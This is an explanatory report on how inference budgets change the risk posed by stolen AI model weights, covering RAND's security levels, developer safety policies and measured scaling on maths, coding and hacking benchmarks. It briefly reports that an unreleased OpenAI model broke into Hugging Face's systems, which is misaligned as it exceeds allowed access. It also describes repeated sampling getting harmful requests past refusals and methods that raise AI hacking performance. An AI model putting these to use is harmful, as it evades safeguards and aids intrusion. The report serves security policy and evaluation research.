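# How inference compute changes what stolen AI model weights are worth

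## Weights, reasoning models and inference budgets

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns during training. In a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, these numbers set how strongly each internal unit affects the next, and together they encode nearly all of the model's abilities. Most leading developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the running model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer, so companies, governments and researchers have tried for some years to work out how much protection each model's weights need.

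Developers usually protect a model's weights more strongly the more dangerous its abilities are. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, complicate this because they perform better when they use more computation on each task, and whoever holds the weights chooses how much to use. A thief might therefore get better performance from a model than its developer ever sold or saw in testing.

### What a thief gets, and what is left to pay

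The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of training for a leading model. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model by giving it good answers to imitate, or by rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. The finished weights form a very large file, estimated at terabytes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

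*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would target a model's weights. They are the product of all the expensive inputs to training, namely the chips, the data and the developer's own improvements to training methods. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to rebuild either model needs all those inputs again, whereas someone who has stolen the weights needs only computation to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to guard than the weights, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

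The thief also escapes the developer's control. A company that sells access can filter answers, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Models learn in post-training to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove such safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, gives this as the reason for guarding the weights of dangerous models. No one can recall a stolen copy, either. Leading models have leaked before. RAND points to one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024, though it treats only one of the two as a clear case. Some developers publish weights on purpose, and since anyone may download these open-weight models, there is nothing to steal.

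The thief still has to pay to run the model. A model of that size does not fit in the memory of one chip, so it needs a group of linked chips, enough electricity and cooling for them, and engineers who can make it all work without the developer's software or help. The cost grows with use, which is measured in tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and three English words make about four tokens. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a page of text costs about a third of a cent, a million tokens cost at most $5, and a billion cost at most $5,000. For the short answers that chatbots gave at the time, this was negligible compared with the cost of training.

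### Computation at the time of use

Running a trained model is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. A developer pays for training once and every later use benefits, but inference must be paid for again with each new task. The amount of inference compute can also be adjusted for each task. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a user can use a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on an easy question, whereas scaling up pre-training raises the cost of every task.

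For about a decade, most progress came from larger training runs. Reasoning models opened another route, which is to use more compute when answering. A reasoning model learns in post-training to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, breaking the problem into steps and comparing possible answers. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line, claiming for example that sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system worked through the riddle line by line, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the bean. The better answer took more compute because the model had to generate every token of its chain of thought as well as the answer itself.

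OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. A chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed the model's accuracy on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rising smoothly with the logarithm of inference compute. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a consensus among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

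An inference budget is the most inference compute that someone allows for one task, measured in tokens, money or chip-hours. It can be used for a longer chain of thought, more attempts, or a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. A capability curve plots a model's performance on a set of tasks against the budget. The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size multiplies the required budget by the same factor, say from $1 to $10 to $100. The curve has reached a plateau where a larger budget brings little or no gain.

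A statement of what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it gives the inference budget. What the model can do also depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out its best performance through better instructions, a better scaffold or further training. Two teams can therefore get different but correct results from testing the same weights.

### Security levels and how developers choose them

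RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, among them password cracking, bribery and armed break-in. It then defined five security levels, each by the attackers that a system at that level should stop. (It sorts the attackers themselves into five matching classes, by their skill and resources.)

| Level | What the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
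| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks of moderate effort | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
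| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The most capable states, on the few targets they care about most |

SL2 mostly means applying ordinary security practices well and everywhere. The higher levels are much more demanding. SL3 requires that far fewer people have access to the weights and that there are two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, all copies of the weights except those in production are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

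RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in May 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter place OpenAI and Anthropic only at or just below SL3. SL3 is enough to keep out criminals, but skilled hackers working for a government could get through.

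The scale does not specify which model needs which level. Developers decide this in their own safety policies, most of which set capability thresholds and tie protective measures to them. The evaluator METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine of them and weight security provisions in eleven.

Google's version shows the reasoning most clearly. For a model that could help groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends a level it calls 2+, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It argues that the groups such a model would help most are unlikely to be good at stealing weights. Google also recommends 2+ for a model with dangerous hacking ability. States might well want that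 model, but Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to soften the effects of a theft, and thinks that higher security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development. For one that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, it recommends SL4, because a thief "with adequate computational resources" could use it to reach much more powerful systems quickly. Google therefore already considers the thief's computing power, at least at the top of its scale.

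Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry apply roughly SL4 security to two kinds of model: those that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and those that could automate the research of large, top-tier teams. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone. Its earlier policy was stricter on paper. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, but now argues that some such commitments only make sense if competitors match them. OpenAI's 2025 rules require security controls for models rated "High" in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging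 Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting those rules again after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

All of these policies need a way to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and testing supplies much of the evidence. Google says that it tries to test with "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute. It adds that its tests should be conservative because others may put significantly more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Google does not specify how much compute is appropriate, and a thief could use more than Google did in its tests.

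### The argument in five steps

The case for worrying about a thief's inference budget runs like this:

1. A model's capability rises with its inference budget.
2. Developers sell their models under deployment settings, which limit reasoning effort, tokens, rate and use, and they test them at budgets below the most that the model could put to good use.
3. Some of the people who could steal the weights can pay for more.
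4. The extra capability matters, for doing harm or for gaining a strategic advantage, and the thief could not get it as easily elsewhere.
5. A developer who sets security by the capability it has observed therefore sets it too low.

Each step in this argument can fail. The capability curve may plateau at a budget that ordinary customers already use. Developers may test with far more compute than they sell. An attacker skilled enough to take the weights may not have the chips to exploit them, or may have better uses for those chips. The extra capability may be mostly in contest mathematics, where it does no harm. It may also be for sale. The relevant measure is the marginal value of theft, meaning what a thief can do with stolen weights beyond what the same budget buys with the best lawful or public alternative, and that could be small. A real gap between tested and achievable capability changes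 the required security only if it carries the model over a threshold that the developer thought was still some way off. Ord also makes an argument in the opposite direction, that a model's weights are less worth stealing if it is expensive to run.

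## How extra inference compute becomes capability

Concern about how much inference compute a thief has rests on the claim that a model does better with more of it. How much better depends on how the user applies the compute. A user can apply it serially, to one line of work in which each step builds on earlier ones, or in parallel, to separate attempts at the same task. Most working systems combine the two, and each has limits that more compute doesn't remove.

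### Longer chains of thought

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it generates. A hard problem may need more sequential steps than one token allows. A chain of thought supplies them, because each intermediate result the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many problems can be solved only with more sequential steps, especially where each stage depends on the result of the last. In experiments on long step-by-step tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 did much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it took a majority vote over several answers given without reasoning, though both methods used about the same number of tokens.

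The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step is 99% reliable and the model never catches its mistakes, a chain of 100 steps comes out right only 37% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the fall to limits on attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, and argues that beyond a certain depth a model needs outside tools. The survey also notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones, but this alone is weak evidence that length causes errors, because hard problems tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers.

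*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by sampling five answers to each question and comparing the short ones with the long ones. Some of the questions were trivial but contained distractions. One kind mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. With five distractors, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. In a prediction task, longer reasoning led models to replace sensible assumptions with plausible but wrong correlations, though a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues built these tasks to provoke failures and saw no such drop on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that longer reasoning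 can reduce capability but not that it usually does.

There is some evidence of the same thing on ordinary benchmarks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) probed six reasoning models for an answer at successive points in their reasoning. By the end, accuracy was 6 to 13 percentage points below its peak. Part of that gap may be noise, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually above the last one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes overthinking that only wastes tokens from overthinking that turns right answers into wrong ones, and a user who can stop the model early avoids both.

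### Many independent attempts

The simplest parallel method is to run the model again. Suppose it solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in 10 independent attempts and 87% in 100. Someone willing to pay for 100 attempts will therefore usually get a success. Testers can easily miss this capability, because the model will fail ten times in a row 82% of the time, and they couldn't tell from those failures that it can do the task at all.

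The formula gives the best case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves it but warns that the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions. If p is zero because the model lacks necessary knowledge, no number of attempts will help. Correlated attempts also help less than the formula predicts. Suppose the 2% is an average over two equally likely situations that look the same from outside. In one, the model has a 4% chance per attempt. In the other, it has misunderstood the task and has no chance. At least one of a hundred attempts then succeeds 49% of the time, instead of the 87% the formula predicts.

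Models given many attempts at a task can end up repeating the same answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen (of the British government's AI Security Institute), Jorgensen and colleagues let commercial models submit up to 999 answers per run, and ended a run when at least three answers in a row amounted to the same thing. Even when the models were told after each wrong answer that it was wrong, about 60% of failed runs on a set of command-line tasks and 99% on a set of software repairs ended in repetition.

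Success across a whole test also grows much more slowly than the formula suggests for any one task. In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured repeated sampling on mathematics and coding problems in a paper called *Large Language Monkeys*, and found slow, steady gains over a very wide range of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a few very hard ones hold back the average. Take an invented test with five equally large groups of tasks, on which a model's chances per attempt are 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Applying the formula to each group and averaging gives:

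| Attempts per task | Share of tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

After the first row, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 20 points because it brings one more group within reach. This gives a straight line on a logarithmic budget axis. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same straight line from a mathematical model in which reasoning is a random walk through a network of learned skills.

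Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that if the number of tasks with success rates near zero follows a power law, then the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of k, and the shape of the first law determines the exponent of the second. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had put to commercial models repeatedly until one got through. Every request eventually succeeded on one small model, Llama 3 8B, so it had no such tail of hard cases, and its curve rose faster than the others. By estimating the spread of single-attempt success rates, a tester can forecast the slope of the curve with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the compute otherwise needed.

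### Choosing among the attempts

The formula counts a task as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the attempts. Researchers call this coverage. The user still has to pick out the right answer, so the final success rate equals coverage multiplied by the chance of choosing correctly when a correct answer is there. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured the two parts separately. Five cheap reasoning models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, and the researchers tried different ways of choosing among the same programs:

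| Way of choosing | Correct out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 457 |
| The model judges its own programs | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first program if the judging gives no result | 437 |
| Keep the program that passes most of the examples in the task | 453 |

When the models judged their own programs, they failed to select a correct one on 81 tasks they had already solved, often because they didn't name any program. Running the programs on the examples worked better and cost 12% to 49% less, depending on the model.

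Many tasks come without examples to run. If answers are short, the user can sample many and choose the most common one. Because this voting method selects the model's most common answer, its gains level off quickly, and if that answer is wrong, more samples won't correct it. Voting is almost useless for the task with a 2% success rate. A scoring model, trained to rate answers, can pick out a rare correct one, and OpenAI's o1 got its best result on the AIME exam this way. But Brown and colleagues found that the gains from using a scoring model also levelled off while coverage kept rising.

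Repeated sampling works best with an exact check. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so the user can keep sampling until one passes. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct proof, the user only needs another attempt. Most checks are less reliable. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests anyway. The first program to pass will be correct two times out of three, however many the user can sample, so more sampling can't match a better model that is right 70% of the time on its first try.

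Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 50 programs for each of many simple coding tasks, accepted those that passed the standard tests, and then ran a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models had more false passes, meaning programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. When the researchers penalized each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if compute was free, because false passes are most likely on the tasks that take many attempts. The models they tested are now old, so the figure of ten may not hold for current ones, but the ceiling applies to any model with an imperfect checker.

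Repeated sampling is very well suited to hacking, because a thief can test each exploit the stolen model writes on a private copy of the target and see whether it works. Proposed changes to a pathogen can only be checked by laboratory work, so a thousand suggestions may be little more useful than ten.

### Long runs with tools

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It runs a command or a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. The results let it correct mistakes, so its chance of success can rise during the run instead of staying fixed at p. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues compacted whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, which let them run agents for up to 30 million tokens.

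Correction depends on good feedback. Yang and colleagues give a simple account of what happens when a model revises its own answers. Let p now be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd

If reviewing its work leads a model to correct 20% of its wrong answers (r) and spoil 5% of its right ones (d), a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. The break-even point is r/(r + d), here 80%. In one experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps. It completed 78 of 160 tasks without reviews, but only 55 when it stopped to review its work after every two steps. Actions in these apps change their data, so the model couldn't discard a bad attempt and start again.

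Models gain more from extra attempts when they get outside feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Nobody can provide that feedback on a question that hasn't been answered before, so the 9-point gain is the better guide for such work.

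*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examines how long a run should go on by comparing long runs with fresh starts. It uses Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one person makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that the first person has the best attempt. Independent sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, on any task where scores vary continuously. An agent that gains more than 400 points for a tenfold increase is benefiting from its earlier work.

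Four commercial agents worked on 14 open-ended programming and research problems for up to 100 million tokens each. At first, several of them gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They slowed after a few compactions, and across all the problems combined, every agent ended up below that rate. Their results were still improving, but fresh starts would have improved them faster. On a puzzle about packing shapes into the smallest possible box, three parallel sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. The best human contestants in programming competitions kept improving for days and eventually overtook the agents, which suggests that the agents did not learn from their own work as people do.

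### Agents that share findings

Parallel agents can share what they learn. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents a shared folder for posting results, failures and ideas. The agents played 25 puzzle games that come without instructions. Teams of five completed 8.0% of the games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents, and it took 33 separate agents to match a team.

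Separate agents failed all 64 attempts at one game, but teams of five solved it in 65% of their trials. Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference, because even if a lone agent's true chance of success were 4.6%, about the highest rate consistent with 64 straight failures, five independent attempts would succeed only 21% of the time. Sharing raised p itself, since once one agent got past a level, the others could start from there. But teams completed only four of the 25 games even once, so the gains were concentrated.

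For sharing to help, each agent also needs clear feedback and enough compute. When Park and colleagues gave each of the five agents a fifth of the usual compute on two of the games, the team did worse than a single agent with the same total. On command-line tasks, where agents couldn't easily tell which partial solution was better, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

AI agents can do better in several small teams than in one large team or working separately. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, work on long technical tasks. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, scoring 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Members of a team copy each other's best solution, which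 helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach too early. Adding a manager to assign the work also backfired, because the other agents had to wait for it.

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a formula for tasks that give a score instead of a pass or fail. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

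The second term grows very slowly with the number of attempts. By exact calculation, the best of 10 attempts lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Teamwork raises the mean, which adds in full to the best score at any budget. A single huge team is only one attempt, so the second term adds nothing to its score. The formula also explains why some strong models gain little from repetition. Runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all scored about the same, so the best was barely better than the average. On one of the 12 tasks, exploiting a flaw in a web browser, a team of ten averaged 5.4 on a 16-step scale and a lone agent averaged 3.75. Wang and colleagues warn that safety tests that run only single agents may understate what teams can do.

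### Serial or parallel

Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best way to divide an inference budget depends on how hard the problem is for the model, and that extra inference let a small model match a much larger one on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this work by planning training and repeated sampling together, and concludes that developers should train smaller models on more data than under the older rules. Such models would be cheaper for a thief to run.

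McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on a set of medical conversations. On research-level mathematics and software repairs, it added less than three percentage points. Those tasks need many steps that build on one another, and a run that is too short makes no progress. Splitting began to help at about 220,000 tokens on the exam but only at 23 million or more on the software repairs.

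However, these figures measure coverage, and the largest gains came on tasks where a user would struggle to tell which of ten answers was right. There is also evidence that small budgets are better spent serially on exam-style questions. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) gave an open-weight model between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens for each graduate-level science question, and refining one answer beat voting among several by 7 to 9 points across that range.

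Serial use of compute seems to suit newer models. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, later models gained less from splitting the compute budget, and three of them did slightly worse on the mathematics problems when they split it (there were only 12 problems, so this is weak evidence). *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives another reason to put compute into individual answers: once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each additional one often takes exponentially more compute. A sensible plan is to let each run continue until it stalls, then use the remaining compute for fresh runs or small teams.

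### Which methods need the weights

Most of these methods work through any paid interface, because repeated attempts, votes, checks, compaction and shared folders are all outside the model. Park and colleagues ran their teams in GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding tool. Liu and colleagues used the coding agents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot offer to customers, and Yang and colleagues paid listed prices for every call. Repeating a request can even overcome refusals, as the 159 harmful requests showed, although a developer who is watching can close the account.

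Someone who holds a model's weights can control its reasoning more directly than a paying customer can. Gema and colleagues could set a token limit for Claude's reasoning, but OpenAI's models offered only low, medium and high effort, with no way to turn reasoning off. With open-weight models, they could insert an empty block of reasoning so that the model answered at once. *The Sequential Edge* forced its model to keep reasoning until it had used a set number of tokens. Someone with the weights can also retrain the model to revise its own work or score its own attempts. Paying customers can do this only if the developer sells a retraining service, and only within the developer's limits.

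## How far capability rises with budget, and where it stops

Extra inference compute greatly improves results on some tasks and does almost nothing on others. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured curves that keep rising to 50 or 100 million tokens per attempt, while an analysis of public benchmark results found that performance levels off in every period it covered. Most of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in tasks and measurement methods, so this section starts with an exact definition of the capability curve.

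### What a capability curve measures

McFadyen and colleagues define the curve run by run. Call the final score of run i sᵢ. On a pass-or-fail task, sᵢ is 1 if the model submits a right answer at any point in the run and 0 if it never does. Call the number of tokens that the model has used when it first reaches that score κᵢ. The score of the run at a budget of t tokens is then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

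and the capability curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all the runs.

Suppose a model attempts one task four times. It succeeds after 2 million tokens in one run, 5 million in another and 40 million in a third, and it never succeeds in the fourth. The curve of success rate against token budget is at zero below 2 million tokens, then rises to 25% at 2 million, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 40 million. A tester who stops every run at 10 million tokens records a 50% success rate.

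That 50% is a lower bound on what the model can do. A curve defined in this way cannot fall, because successes at a smaller budget still count at a larger one. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, a larger budget would probably raise the score, but the tester can't tell by how much. A flat curve shows only that more tokens no longer help with this scaffold. A better scaffold might make the curve rise again.

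Like coverage, this score counts any right answer the model submits, even one it later replaces with a wrong answer, so it misses the damage that overlong reasoning can do. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer of each run, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on software repairs. In a small trial, using a second model to pick the best answer recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

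METR adds, in a note on ways to measure agents, that one long run is not quite the same as separate runs at each budget. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so the first agent's progress after a day may understate what it could do with a one-day budget. METR does not know how large this effect is.

### Results for twelve models

McFadyen and colleagues drew curves for 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks. Six of the models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were tested on five of the benchmarks: FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and HealthBench (medical conversations). For the two hacking benchmarks, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results. These covered ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks,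 in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden string, and five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Each model made five runs per task, with a cap that ranged from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The researchers ran the non-hacking tasks with and without telling the model whether each submission was right. On the hacking tasks, the model always found out when it had succeeded.

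The table compares scores at the cap with scores at the largest budget that published tests usually allow, averaged over models and both conditions. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual maximum (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
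| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, a small raw gain like those of the last two benchmarks, but its budget rose by only 37% because the largest published budgets for command-line tasks are already generous. Relative to the budget increase, its gain is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. Only HealthBench clearly plateaus, with almost no gain from more than 600 times the usual budget.

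The two large gains are averages over very different models, with a reported spread of about 10 or 11 points in either direction. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the 12 FrontierMath problems.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work for a wider audience, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This figure seems to clash with the table because the starting budgets differ. McFadyen and colleagues start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, whereas AISI starts from 1 million, where much of the improvement is still to come. The 25% is also probably a relative gain, since AISI gives about 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the gains in the table are about 12 points. Success on the software benchmarks ended near 66%, so a relative gain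 of 25% would be about 13 points.

Which figure matters depends on how many tokens the tester allows per attempt. Published tests of both software benchmarks range from less than 1 million tokens per attempt to the maximums in the table. Testers miss most of what AISI describes at the bottom of that range and very little at the top.

### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the last doubling of the token budget adds less than 0.3 points (a slope of less than 1 point per tenfold increase). By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. But the threshold is low. Each model made 355 runs on the capture-the-flag tasks, and two more successes during the last doubling are enough for its curve to count as rising.

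On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off before the usual budget of 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six levelled off before 5 million. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed, and on HealthBench every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

Some of these plateaus come from runs that ended early. Without feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro and all of them on HealthBench. A higher cap would not have helped those runs, because they stopped before reaching it. On TerminalBench, over a third of the runs without feedback used their whole budget, so some of those that failed might have succeeded with more tokens. A thief might get some of the flat curves to rise again by using a scaffold that breaks the model out of its repetition, though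 nobody has shown this for these benchmarks.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at the cap. On hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, they also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, but on the exam, software repairs and medical conversations, that gain had little to do with a model's age. Most of the improvement between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Newer models used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks where the researchers could compare them, but this contributed less. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

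### Hacking and the length of tasks

The strongest evidence for rising curves comes from hacking, which is also where many thieves would gain most from a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, describes a change in late 2025. Older models had levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers normally allowed. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to their scores. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These late solutions are better evidence of a real rise than the steady gain per doubling, since they include tasks that the models had never solved with a smaller budget.

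A user would usually stop before the curve flattens. AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is very high at small budgets, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake. Once the cost per success reaches its lowest point, starting a new attempt is better value than extending the current one.

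Performance in simulated attacks on whole networks also rises with token budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget and did not plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. McFadyen and colleagues later used a partly different set of models and found that two of five did not improve with budget on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early in the attack, while Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, had completed most of the 32 steps and had little room to improve.

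AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that, in further tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A real target would have defenders monitoring the network and shutting down intrusions, so using millions more tokens might get the attacker caught instead of helping it succeed.

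AISI explains the steady rise by the length of the tasks. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Longer tasks took more tokens, though with a lot of scatter, so each increase in the budget lets models complete more of the longer tasks. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may well matter most for safety. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

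Larger token budgets let models complete much longer hacking tasks. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the best models at the time, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

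The 14-hour figure is rough, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. According to AISI's earlier account of the same suite, the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks. The human times for many of the tasks are experts' guesses. Without a token limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

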